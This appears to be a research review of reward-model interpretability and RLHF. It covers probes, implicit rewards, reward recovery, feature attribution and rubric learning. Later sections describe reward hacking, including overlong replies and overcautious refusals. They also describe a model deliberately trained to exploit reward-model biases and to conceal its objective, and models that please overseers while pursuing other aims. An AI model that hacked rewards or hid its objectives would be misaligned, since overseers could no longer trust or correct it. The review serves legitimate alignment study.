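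They compared each tuned model with its untuned version and picked the five layers whose feed-forward weights had changed most. (Pythia-70m, the smallest model, has only six layers.) They trained sparse autoencoders on these layers and used the reconstructed activations in the later steps. They then took film reviews that contained a word rated in VADER and made three versions of each, with a positive, a neutral and a negative word, such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful". The label for "great" was the distance between the activations on "great" and "okay". The label for "awful" was the negative of the distance between the activations on "awful" and "okay". Finally, they trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the activations, put the labels on the same scale as the reward, and compared the probe's predictions with the VADER ratings.

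A distance is never negative, so the researchers added the minus sign themselves, knowing which version was the negative one. Predicting a word's sign correctly shows only that the activations distinguish positive words from negative ones. To show that the model had learned how much reward each word gets, the probe would have to rank words correctly by strength. The method also assumes that words with larger rewards move the activations further from those for the neutral word, but an unusual word might move them just as far.

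The table gives the results. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that the probe orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, so guessing would give 0.

| Model | τ with the true ratings | p-value | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
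| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

The best of these correlations means the probe ordered only about 55% of word pairs correctly, and the other two are too small to distinguish from chance. For GPT-Neo-125m, the probe gave "masterpiece" 1.3 and "good" 1.4, although their true ratings are 3.1 and 1.9.

The probe's sign accuracy is hard to reconcile with its correlations. If a third of the tested words were negative, a probe with this accuracy would rank most positive words above most negative ones, so τ would be roughly 0.3 even if the strengths it assigned were random. The two tests may have used different sets of words, or one set of figures may be wrong.

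The probe on GPT-Neo-125m predicted −0.81 for "precious", while the true rating is 2.7. Marks and colleagues use this word to illustrate how a model's learned feedback can diverge from people's preferences, but a faulty probe could also produce the same number. One way to find out would be to check whether tuning had made the model more or less likely to write "precious".

The researchers also found that the probe was less accurate on words that the tuned models seldom wrote, and they suggest that the models had failed to learn the rewards for those words. This is plausible, since reinforcement learning only rewards words that the policy writes. Another possible explanation is that the activations for rare words are harder to read.

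### Why an accuracy of 99.8% shows so little

For two further tasks, Marks and colleagues tuned four models with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. One task used HH-RLHF to make the models behave like helpful assistants, and the other used a dataset in which the preferred reply is the more toxic one. Neither task has a known reward for each word, so the researchers had Llama-3-8B grade texts from HH-RLHF for toxicity, danger and bias, and generate positive, neutral and negative rewrites of them. They then used a probe to classify texts as positive or negative rewrites from the models' activations. Its accuracy was between 99.80% and 100% for every model on both tasks.

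A probe that predicted human choices on HH-RLHF could not be that accurate, because annotators disagree too much, and fully trained reward models probably reach an accuracy only in the low seventies. This probe's labels recorded whether Llama had produced a deliberately harmless or a deliberately toxic rewrite. The two versions of a text differ in so many words that almost any numerical representation would separate them. A single direction accounted for 97% of the variation in the probe's inputs.

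The problem is clearest in the toxicity task. It rewarded what the other task penalised, so the researchers swapped the positive and negative labels. For each of the four models, accuracy on the two tasks differed by no more than 0.1 points. A probe that separates toxic text from polite text does equally well whichever kind is labelled positive, so this test can't distinguish a model trained to be harmless from one trained to be toxic.

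Marks and colleagues also checked the word-reward probes using GPT-4, which described the autoencoders' features and picked out those that seemed relevant to positive sentiment. These features were active on 14% to 20% of the inputs that the probe rated strongly positive, compared with 4% to 9% for the average feature. Ablating them lowered the average reward of the models' text from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m and from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m, but did not change it in GPT-Neo-125m. The features seem to contribute a little to the rewarded behaviour in two of the three models. Ablating the same number of random features would show whether the drops are specific to the selected features.

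### Would the untuned model do as well?

A learned feedback pattern is by definition something that tuning added, so the natural control is to run the same pipeline on the untuned model. The study's baseline was instead a probe with random weights on a tuned model. Its τ of −0.037 shows that a random probe doesn't work, but it doesn't show that tuning added anything for a trained probe to find.

An untuned model would probably get most of the signs right. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) derived sentiment directions from the activations of GPT-2 and Pythia models, which were trained only to predict text. It used adjectives in sentences such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it." Its Pythia models had 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, many more than the three models in the word-reward task, so the result may not fully apply to them. On HH-RLHF,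 Galatolo and Beloucif's linear probes did about equally well on pretrained and tuned models.

A side experiment by Marks and colleagues comes closest to the missing control. They tuned Pythia-70m with a different sentiment reward and had GPT-4 describe 50 features from the tuned model and 50 from the untuned one. Opinions or reviews of films came up in 21 descriptions for the tuned model and 13 for the untuned model. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also point out that the example texts were film reviews, so GPT-4 may have described a feature for negative opinions in general as one for negative film reviews.

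A stricter experiment would use a reward that the model could not have learned in pretraining. Researchers could give each word a random value, so that "table" earns 3 points and "wonderful" loses 2, tune a model on that reward, and then run the probe. If the probe recovered the random values, the model could only have learned them from tuning.

### Reading the reward from output probabilities

A policy's probabilities offer a more direct way to measure what tuning changed. The formula that Christian and colleagues used, in a weighted version, to compare Gemma with Llama turns the change in a reply's probability into an implicit reward, the reward that the policy behaves as if it maximised:

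implicit reward = β log(π(reply) / π_ref(reply))

Here π is the probability that the tuned policy gives the reply, π_ref is the probability that the starting (reference) model gives it, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. As with ordinary reward scores, only differences in score between replies to the same request are meaningful.

Take two invented replies, with β = 0.1:

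| Reply | Log-probability before tuning | After tuning | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −60 | −55 | 0.5 |
| B | −40 | −42 | −0.2 |

The difference is 0.7, so by the Bradley–Terry formula this policy implies a 67% chance that a person prefers A. The tuned policy is still about 440,000 times as likely to write B as A, because B was far more probable before tuning. The implicit reward measures only how much tuning changed each response's probability.

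DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss, where an ordinary reward model would put its score. Training therefore adjusted exactly this reward in the models that Marks and colleagues tuned with DPO. Comparing it with the annotators' choices on held-out HH-RLHF pairs would have tested how well the models had learned human feedback, without a probe or rewritten texts.

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the formula is exact only if training has found the best possible policy. In practice, the policy never generates most possible replies during training. If a phrase never appears in the replies it does generate, the phrase's probability may hardly change, however highly the reward model would have scored it. The implicit reward then correctly reflects how the policy changed, but it is a poor guide to the reward model.

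### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

An implicit reward can also serve as a reward model, ranking replies that another model wrote. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with ordinary ones, which they call explicit. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. Earlier studies had found that implicit ones tend to rank new replies less accurately.

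Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good replies without learning to write them. Researchers had suggested that its task was harder than an explicit model's, because it raises a reply's reward by making the reply more probable, which seems to require learning both. But an implicit reward model can score every correct reply higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ while making correct replies at most e^(δ/β) times as probable as before. With a margin of 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the starting model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer, the tuned model's chance could still be only about one in 45 million.

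They confirmed this with a puzzle in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The task is to find a route through a network of connected points that visits every point once and returns to the start. Both kinds of reward model started from Pythia-1B and learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones. On new examples, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%, yet the implicit model never generated a valid route.

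Razin and colleagues favour the explanation that implicit rewards depend more heavily on the particular tokens in a reply than explicit rewards do. As a simplified example, suppose a model answers a question with "great" 20% of the time and "excellent" 20% of the time, and training on pairs in which "great" was the preferred answer doubles its share to 40%. If the other answers shrink in proportion, "excellent" falls to 15%. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward of "great" is now 0.07 and that of "excellent" is −0.03, although the two words mean nearly the same. An explicit reward model computes its score from the activation, so if the activations for the two words are similar, training that raises one score will also raise the other.

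Researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models held up better when the researchers paraphrased the test replies or translated them into another language. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and programming, which tested new subjects rather than new wordings.

A low implicit reward for a sentence may mean that tuning made the policy less likely to express that idea, or only less likely to word it that way. Scoring several paraphrases of the same reply would help distinguish the two.

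### Rebuilding a reward from samples

Computing an implicit reward requires the probabilities from both models, which companies often don't release. The IR³ method of Beigi and colleagues, published in February 2026, needs only samples of text. For each request, it takes one reply from the tuned policy and four from the starting model, and trains a new network to pick out the tuned policy's reply. The network gives each reply a number R, and the chance that reply i came from the tuned policy is

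P(i) = e^R(i) / Σ e^R(j)

where the sum runs over all five replies. The right value of this probability depends on how much more often the tuned policy writes each reply than the starting model does. If it writes one of them three times as often, and the others equally often, the right answer for that reply is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 43%. The formula gives 43% when R is log 3 for that reply and 0 for the rest. A network that does this task perfectly therefore learns log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each request. That is the implicit reward divided by β, and the network has learned it without seeing a single probability.

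To test the method, Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B with five known reward models and tried to recover each one from 50,000 sets of replies. They then trained a new policy on the recovered reward and had GPT-4 compare its replies with those of the original tuned policy. A win rate of 50% would mean GPT-4 preferred each policy's replies equally often.

| Known reward model | Rank correlation with the recovered reward | Pairs of replies in the same order | Win rate of the new policy |
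|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on HH-RLHF | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

These correlations are far higher than those for the VADER words, but the paper's introduction overstates them as at least 0.89 in every case. ArmoRM was the hardest to recover, perhaps because its weights change with every request.

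Beigi and colleagues also report that each known reward and its recovered version shared 89% to 93% of their top tenth of replies, where reward hacking is most likely. That is surprisingly high, because a correlation of 0.9 would give an overlap of only about two thirds if both rewards followed bell curves. The recovered reward may be unusually accurate for the highest-scoring replies, or the overlap calculation may differ from its description.

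The win rates are good evidence that the recovered reward captures most of the change in behaviour. In contests against the tuned policy, the untuned model won 18.2%, a model trained to imitate the tuned policy's replies won 38.5%, and a policy trained on the recovered reward won 48.1%. DPO, with the tuned policy's replies as the preferred ones, did slightly better, at 49.6%. IR³'s advantage over DPO is that it produces a separate network with a reward head, whose scores researchers can split into features.

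### Splitting the recovered reward into features

Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into feature contributions with a sparse autoencoder trained on the new network's last activation. To find features responsible for reward hacking, they compared each feature's average contribution on replies known to be hacks with its usual contribution. They flagged a feature as suspicious if it raised the reward on the hacks and its contribution there was more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, suppose a feature for restating the question usually contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it contributes 0.5 on the hacks, it is three standard deviations above normal and is flagged.

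The method found 22 such features for a policy that wrote overlong replies. GPT-4o's labels for them fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The method found 19 for a policy that refused too often, covering stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety. The total contribution of the suspicious features distinguished hacked replies from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules based on length or the original reward score.

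The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that IR³ needs roughly 100 to 500 replies already labelled as a particular kind of hack, although they also write that it finds these patterns without being told what to look for. The method can show which features lie behind a known problem but is much less suited to finding an unknown one.

Further training provided stronger evidence than the labels. The researchers subtracted the suspicious part from the recovered reward and trained the overcautious policy on the result. Its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The best of five earlier methods for reducing reward hacking lowered refusals of harmless requests only to 14.5%. Penalising an equal number of random features would show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right ones.

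All these features belong to the new network, which learned to tell two models' texts apart, and they may not match those inside the policy or the original reward model. The recovered reward also includes anything that distinguishes the tuned policy's writing, even accidental habits that the original reward model never scored highly. For example, if the policy happened to start using more semicolons during training, semicolons would appear to have been rewarded.

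### Knowing a reward and pursuing it

The implicit reward shows only that a policy behaves as if it maximised something, not that the policy represents the reward or chooses its words to earn it. A language model given this year's research on LMArena could correctly report that the site's users like headings and lists but still write plain paragraphs, so it would have information about the reward without pursuing it. A policy trained on LMArena votes could learn to write lists without any representation of votes or reward models.

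TurnTrout's 2022 forum essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning usually produces systems that don't pursue reward itself. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations for recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The robot may later learn that pressing a button delivers the reward directly, but it has no reason to press the button because its training never strengthened that behaviour.

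The essay argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. If the robot earns reward only by binning rubbish, selecting for reward also selects for binning rubbish. This is the essay's reply to the objection that training should select for systems that want reward because it selects for systems that get high reward. Evolution similarly selected for reproductive success but did not produce people who care mainly about it.

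According to the essay, a system most easily comes to pursue reward if some of its decisions already aim at reward, because training can then strengthen those decisions. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward models before its tuning begins, but the essay acknowledges that its argument does not yet cover systems that start from a pretrained model.

The essay also offers a test that classifies a system as a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Ordinary training data can't be used for this test if reward always accompanies finishing the task, because a reward optimizer and a system that aims to finish the task would then behave identically and have the same implicit reward. Researchers have to create cases where a system can either get the reward or finish the task, but not both.

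Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, now study reward seeking as a topic in its own right. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* gives special attention to models that seek reward by pleasing their overseers now so that they can achieve some other aim later. No method that reconstructs a reward from behaviour during training could reveal that other aim.

### A model trained to exploit reward models

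Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) studied a model that its developers had trained to exploit reward model biases it had learned about, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model in what the company calls an auditing game. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment and repeats much of it with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. It reports that methods developed during the game later informed audits of production models.

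In the replication, the researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring replies that recommend films, encourage people to vote, add chocolate to recipes or write numbers with needless decimal places. Afterwards, the model could explain these biases when questioned.

The second stage trained the model to act on that knowledge. The researchers collected several replies to each request, using instructions that made the model exploit the biases to different degrees. A classifier counted how many of the relevant biases each reply exploited, and DPO trained the model to prefer the replies with the highest counts to those with the lowest. The count served as the reward, and no actual reward model with these biases was used. The original experiment had used reinforcement learning at this point. A final stage trained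 the model not to reveal its objective, and afterwards the questioning methods that had exposed it largely stopped working.

The evidence that the model pursues the reward comes from five biases that the researchers left out of the second stage. The model had read about these biases in the documents, but its DPO training contained no examples where they were relevant. DPO still made the model exploit them more often, along with the biases it had practised. Separate habits for each practised bias would not explain this. Models fine-tuned only on the high-scoring replies had read the same documents but did not generalise in this way, so knowing about a reward doesn't determine whether a model acts on that knowledge.

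The result doesn't quite establish that the model pursues reward. DPO may have taught it something simpler, such as adding the odd touches described in the documents. To test this, researchers could give the model a new document reporting that reward models now penalise film recommendations. A model that pursued reward should stop recommending films, while one that had only learned to add odd touches would probably continue.

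For the original audit, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's own activations and on the synthetic documents. An autoencoder trained on documents about reward model biases may learn features for those biases whether or not the model acts on them, so the replication used a publicly available autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues summed each feature's activation on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, across all the requests in their DPO data, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

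One of them, feature 30277, was active at the points in replies where the model exploited a bias: a country's population in brackets, an unnecessary decimal, a film recommendation, an appeal to vote. It was also active where the synthetic documents described the biases or mentioned the study that had supposedly discovered them. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model had learned an internal link between exploiting the biases and what it had read about them.

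That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In the original Llama, the same feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. The synthetic documents are about machine learning, and populations and decimals look technical too, so the feature might have been active on much of this text before any further training. Film recommendations and appeals to vote are harder to explain this way. Running the original model on the same replies and documents would show how much of the activity was new.

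The researchers don't report ablating the feature, so it is also unclear whether the model depends on it to exploit the biases. If ablating it reduced exploitation of all five held-out biases but left ordinary answers unchanged, the case for a shared objective would be much stronger. The researchers didn't run an auditing game of their own either, and they say they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped a team discover what the model was doing.

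## Are reward models easier to interpret than the policies they train?

Researchers have struggled to find a policy's objective in its activations, even when they trained the objective into it themselves. The objective may be easier to find in the reward model, which only scores replies. Nadaf gives three reasons to think so. First, a reward model outputs one number, whereas a language model outputs a probability for each of 50,000 or more tokens. Second, the head multiplies every activation by the same weight vector w, so a researcher knows in advance which direction matters. Third, each preference pair already provides two replies to the same request to compare.

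Researchers who study policies can get some of these advantages too. They often pick two possible next tokens, such as "Yes" and "No", and study the difference between their logits. That difference is also a single number, and it has a fixed direction, the output layer's vector for "Yes" minus its vector for "No". However, a reward model's number covers an entire reply, not just the next token. Preference pairs are less controlled than the pairs researchers write for experiments, because two full replies usually differ in many ways at once.

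In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue more generally that objectives are simpler than the means of achieving them. They borrow an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A passenger in a strange city can't predict each turn a friend will make while driving to the airport, but can predict that they will arrive there. Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to stay about as complex as they are now while AI systems grow more capable and harder to follow, so the gap in complexity should widen. Developers can also examine the reward on its own, before they train anything on it. This is useful because a policy's bad behaviour alone doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to find a good policy.

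But a simple objective may still need a complicated network to evaluate it. "Give a correct proof" is a short instruction, but a network that recognises correct proofs has to encode a lot of mathematics. Recognising a correct answer may still be easier than producing one. In Razin and colleagues' route puzzle, a model that recognised valid routes almost perfectly never generated one.

### Reading a provisional score at each layer

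Nadaf's study of two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, puts the three advantages to work. It starts from the running total that the attention and feed-forward blocks build up. If h₀ is the last token's vector before the first layer, and aₖ and mₖ are what the two blocks of layer k add to it, the last activation is

h = h₀ + Σ (aₖ + mₖ)

Multiplying both sides by w and adding the constant b splits the score over the layers:

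r = w·h₀ + Σ (w·aₖ + w·mₖ) + b

This again treats the rescaling step before the head as fixed. Stopping the sum after layer k gives a provisional score,

rₖ = w·hₖ + b

which is what the network would return if the remaining layers added nothing. Nadaf calls this method the Reward Lens, after the logit lens, which applies a language model's output layer to its earlier activations to read off a provisional next word. For a preference pair, Nadaf subtracts the rejected reply's provisional score from the preferred reply's and records the first layer at which this gap reaches half its final value. If the final gap is 6 points and the provisional gap first passes 3 after layer 29 of 32, the preference forms about 0.9 of the way through.

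Nadaf ran both models on 200 RewardBench pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness, and on 95 pairs for verbosity. The figures after ± are standard deviations across pairs.

| Pairs | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
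| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, the gap between the better and worse replies along w appears in the late layers for every kind of pair. The network may compute the preference well before then, because training doesn't require the middle layers to represent it along w. A middle layer could hold all the information needed to tell the two replies apart in another direction, which the last layers then map onto w. Training a separate probe at each layer would test this. In the GPT-J reward model, at least, Riggs and Brinkmann found features in layer 12 of 28 that affected the score.

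ArmoRM's preference seems to form earlier and less regularly. ArmoRM's gate plays no part in the measurement, though Nadaf attributes the difference to it. The gate's weights vary with the request, so the library uses the plain average of the 19 scores' weight vectors as w. The gate also can't have changed the activations, because ArmoRM's developers froze the underlying network before they trained the gate.

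The size of the final gap may be a simpler explanation. If the two replies end up almost level along the averaged direction, a small chance fluctuation in an early layer can reach half the final gap. Across the four kinds of pair, the smaller ArmoRM's final gap, the earlier the recorded depth. Two orderings of four items would match by chance only one time in 24, but this is still weak evidence. A better test would repeat the measurement with the weights ArmoRM actually uses for each request.

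### Large contributions and large effects

The same sum also shows how much each block contributes to the gap. Skywork's last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 198 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness, and ArmoRM's was in at least 192. This isn't independent evidence that preferences form late, because the contributions of a layer's two blocks add up to the change in the provisional gap at that layer.

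The ranking also reveals little about what the network is judging. Any two of the four kinds of pair shared at least nine of Skywork's ten leading blocks, so a researcher could hardly tell a judgement about safety from one about correctness from the ranking. In ArmoRM, any two kinds shared six to eight of the ten.

Nadaf then tested whether the score depends on the blocks that contribute most. For one helpfulness pair, one correctness pair and one safety pair, Nadaf patched each of the 64 blocks in turn, replacing its output with the one it gave on the rejected reply. The table shows the rank correlation between the blocks' contributions and the effects of patching them, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

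| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair, the feed-forward blocks in Skywork's last three layers contributed most, with 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching them hardly changed the score. Patching the feed-forward block in the first layer changed it most, by 30.31 points, followed by the feed-forward block in the second layer (11.53) and the first attention block (6.09). On the correctness pair, attention blocks in the middle of the network had the largest effects.

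Nadaf attributes this to redundancy. Parallel paths through the network compensate for changes to a late block, but nothing downstream can restore what a damaged early layer should have supplied. Nadaf also acknowledges that each correlation comes from a single pair. The significance tests treat the 64 blocks as the sample, so even a very small p-value describes only that pair.

Redundancy can't explain the result for the last feed-forward block, because only the rescaling step and the head come after it. Replacing the block's output at the last token should change the score by roughly the amount the block contributes to the gap. A change close to zero suggests that the patch never reached the last token. The library's method makes this likely when the preferred text is longer. It copies activations position by position from the start and stops where the shorter text ends, so the last token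 of the longer text keeps its original activation. The head uses only that token, so patching the last block doesn't change the score, however much the block contributes.

The effects in the early layers look too large. Replacing all of the preferred reply's information with the rejected reply's would change the score by the gap between their scores, which averaged 6.4 points on Skywork's helpfulness pairs. A change of 30 points suggests that the patch disrupted the network's normal processing. This may be because the two replies have different words at the same position, so the patch combines the vector for one word with the first block's output for another.

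Researchers could avoid both problems by using replies of equal length that differ in a word or two. Running the library's check for abnormal activations on these patches would also help. Until then, the negative correlations are weak evidence about how reward models work.

Nadaf also suggests that attribution and patching disagree more in reward models than in language models, but tested no language model, so the comparison with policies remains open. A fairer test would run the same methods on Skywork and on the Llama model it started from. Nadaf expects the disagreement to widen in larger reward models, which have more redundant paths. If it does, any interpretability advantage over policies may shrink with size.

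### Reward functions for simple games

Michaud and colleagues believed they were the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to learned reward functions. They trained reward functions for video games on the games' true rewards, which lack the noise and bias of human judgements, but the functions still relied on surprising cues.

Michaud and colleagues studied a learned reward function for a game in which an agent on a grid had to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The function received pictures from before and after each move. Under the game's rule, a move earned 1 point if the agent now covered a goal that had been visible before. The researchers measured how sensitive the learned reward was to each pixel and found that it depended almost entirely on the second picture, so the function couldn't be applying that rule. They guessed that it gave 1 whenever no goal was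 visible, which works because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They confirmed this with hand-made pictures. The function returned about 1 when the goal was deleted, about 0 when there were two goals and the agent stood on one, and a negative number when there were many goals.

In a game with two goals, a policy trained on this faulty function still did as well as one trained on the true reward. The function gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for anything else, so reaching a goal was still the best move. The function would fail badly if the game contained an object that deleted the goals, because it would reward the agent for fetching that object.

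Michaud and colleagues also studied two Atari games by blurring parts of the screen and recording how much the learned reward changed. The learned reward depended mainly on the ball in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest. The Seaquest display changes at the moment a player earns a point, while the Breakout display changes one step later. Hiding the display made the Seaquest rewards much noisier but did not change the Breakout rewards. The table gives the points that policies earned in each version of the games.

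| Game | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, display visible | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, display hidden | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest, display visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, display hidden | 934 | 540 |

Removing the display, its main cue, did not ruin the Seaquest reward function. Its policy earned 24% fewer points, while the policy trained on the true reward, which never depended on the display, earned 47% fewer. The Breakout function correctly tracked the ball, but its policy earned less than 40% as much as one trained on the true reward. Knowing which cue a reward function used was therefore a poor guide to how well its policy would perform.

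One reason is that these methods treat all changes in a reward as equally important. Doubling every reward changes the outputs a lot but leaves the best policy unchanged, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes may change few numbers but alters the policy. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed replacing a reward function with a simpler, equivalent one before visualising it. They found that the simplified versions were often much easier to understand. For chatbot reward models, comparing only replies to the same request achieves part of this simplification by removing each request's offset.

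### The network beneath the score

The main reason to doubt that reward models are easier to interpret is that a reward model is a language model with a different last layer. When developers turn an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into a reward model, they remove an output layer of about half a billion weights. The other 7.5 billion remain and pose the same problems for interpretability. Only the step from the last activation to the score becomes simpler. However, a reward model can be easier to study because it can be smaller than its policy. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy.

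Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, hypothesises that reward models develop separate groups of components for rare situations, and that these are unreliable because they get little training. The paper contains no experiments, but if the hypothesis is right, an analysis of ordinary pairs could miss the parts of the reward model that a policy is most likely to exploit.

Access is a more immediate obstacle. Nadaf's methods need a model's weights, and leading companies keep their reward models closed. In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, an Interconnects newsletter post from the early months of ChatGPT, Nathan Lambert asked companies to let researchers query these models. He pointed out that the reward model was the one part of the process outsiders had never been able to probe. Outsiders can query a closed policy, but they usually can't get scores from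 a closed reward model.

Understanding a reward model completely would not be enough to understand the policy trained on it. The policy may have learned only some of the behavior the reward model scores highly, and it may not pursue any of that behavior as a goal.

### How much training still uses a single learned score?

Companies now train many models partly or wholly without a reward model of this kind. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes between trained reward models, fixed rules and language models that act as judges.

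Rules can supply the reward where a program can check the answer. A mathematics solution might earn 1 if its final answer matches the known one, and code might earn the share of tests it passes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as an example of this approach. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes such rewards as interpretable and less open to reward hacking, and notes that they take little compute. Anyone with the code can read what it rewards without using probes or autoencoders, although a policy can still exploit gaps in the tests.

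When no program can check an answer, developers often have a language model grade it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research assistant on rubric scores. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. A judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the result is combined with a rule-based check in a ratio of nine to one. *AgentOmnia* (2026) trains agents on rules and rubrics alone and turns both into a pass or fail.

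Large general-purpose models use similar methods. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though the descriptions are often partial. DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model, which writes out a judgement, for tasks that are hard to check. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, says this model replaces reward models that return a single number on such tasks.

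Developers still use reward models that give a single score. *GLM-5* (2026) reports using them alongside rules and generative reward models, as well as more than 10,000 programming tasks that tests can check. OpenAI's researchers wrote in March 2026 that reward models trained on millions of human judgements shape what the company's models learn. None of these sources measures how much training relies on each kind of reward. Learned scores seem to be used less than before mainly on tasks with checkable answers, and to matter most for qualities such as tone and helpfulness, where human preference is the standard.

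A language model acting as a judge lacks the reward head's fixed direction w, so interpreting it is the same problem as interpreting any other language model. Its criteria are readable, but a policy trained on them may still behave badly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics raised a model's coverage of the required points in science answers from 51.8 to 62.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs. But at most 1% of the answers it preferred passed a test for avoiding redundancy, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. Another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, did not rate the extra completeness as worth the extra length.

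### Learning a rubric from a reward model

Rubrics can also explain a learned reward model. Sodhi and colleagues' method, ARGO, trains a language model to write criteria that lead a judge to the reward model's choices. The judge's weights stay fixed, and the model that writes the criteria gets feedback on earlier attempts in its next instructions.

The measure of success takes account of how sure the reward model is. Let p be the probability that the reward model implies for the first reply winning, and q the judge's probability. The rubric's error on the pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

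p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If p is 55% and q is 45%, they rank the two replies in opposite order, but the error is only 0.02. If p is 80% and q is 30%, the error is 0.53. Getting the clear cases right therefore reduces a rubric's error the most.

In the best rubric for a reward model trained on ordinary users' choices, relevance and directness come first, followed by concrete material such as code, lists or steps ("highly valued even if minor inaccuracies"), and accuracy comes fourth. The reward model also seems to favour replies that accept the user's premise over those that question it. In the rubric for the reward model trained on experts' choices, factual accuracy comes second, after delivering exactly what the user asked for with few extras.

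In another test, the reward model had learned from people's comparisons of how web pages looked. Its rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons. Because the raters were judging appearance, this doesn't mean the model failed to learn their preferences, but a developer who wants working pages needs another source of reward, as Sodhi and colleagues conclude.

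Rubrics trained on ordinary users' choices were about 64% accurate, compared with about 76% for those trained on the reward model's choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in human labels. That seems likely, but the reward model's choices would also be easy to predict if it had replaced users' varied tastes with one simple bias. The 76% also includes agreement the judge would have reached without a learned rubric, since any competent judge and any decent reward model will often favour the same reply.

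### What rubrics and features can each reveal

A rubric describes a reward model's overall priorities in ordinary language, which no list of sparse autoencoder features has done so far. Anyone can test the rubric by checking how well it predicts the reward model's choices on new pairs. ARGO needs only the reward model's scores, so a company could let outsiders run it on a closed model without releasing the weights.

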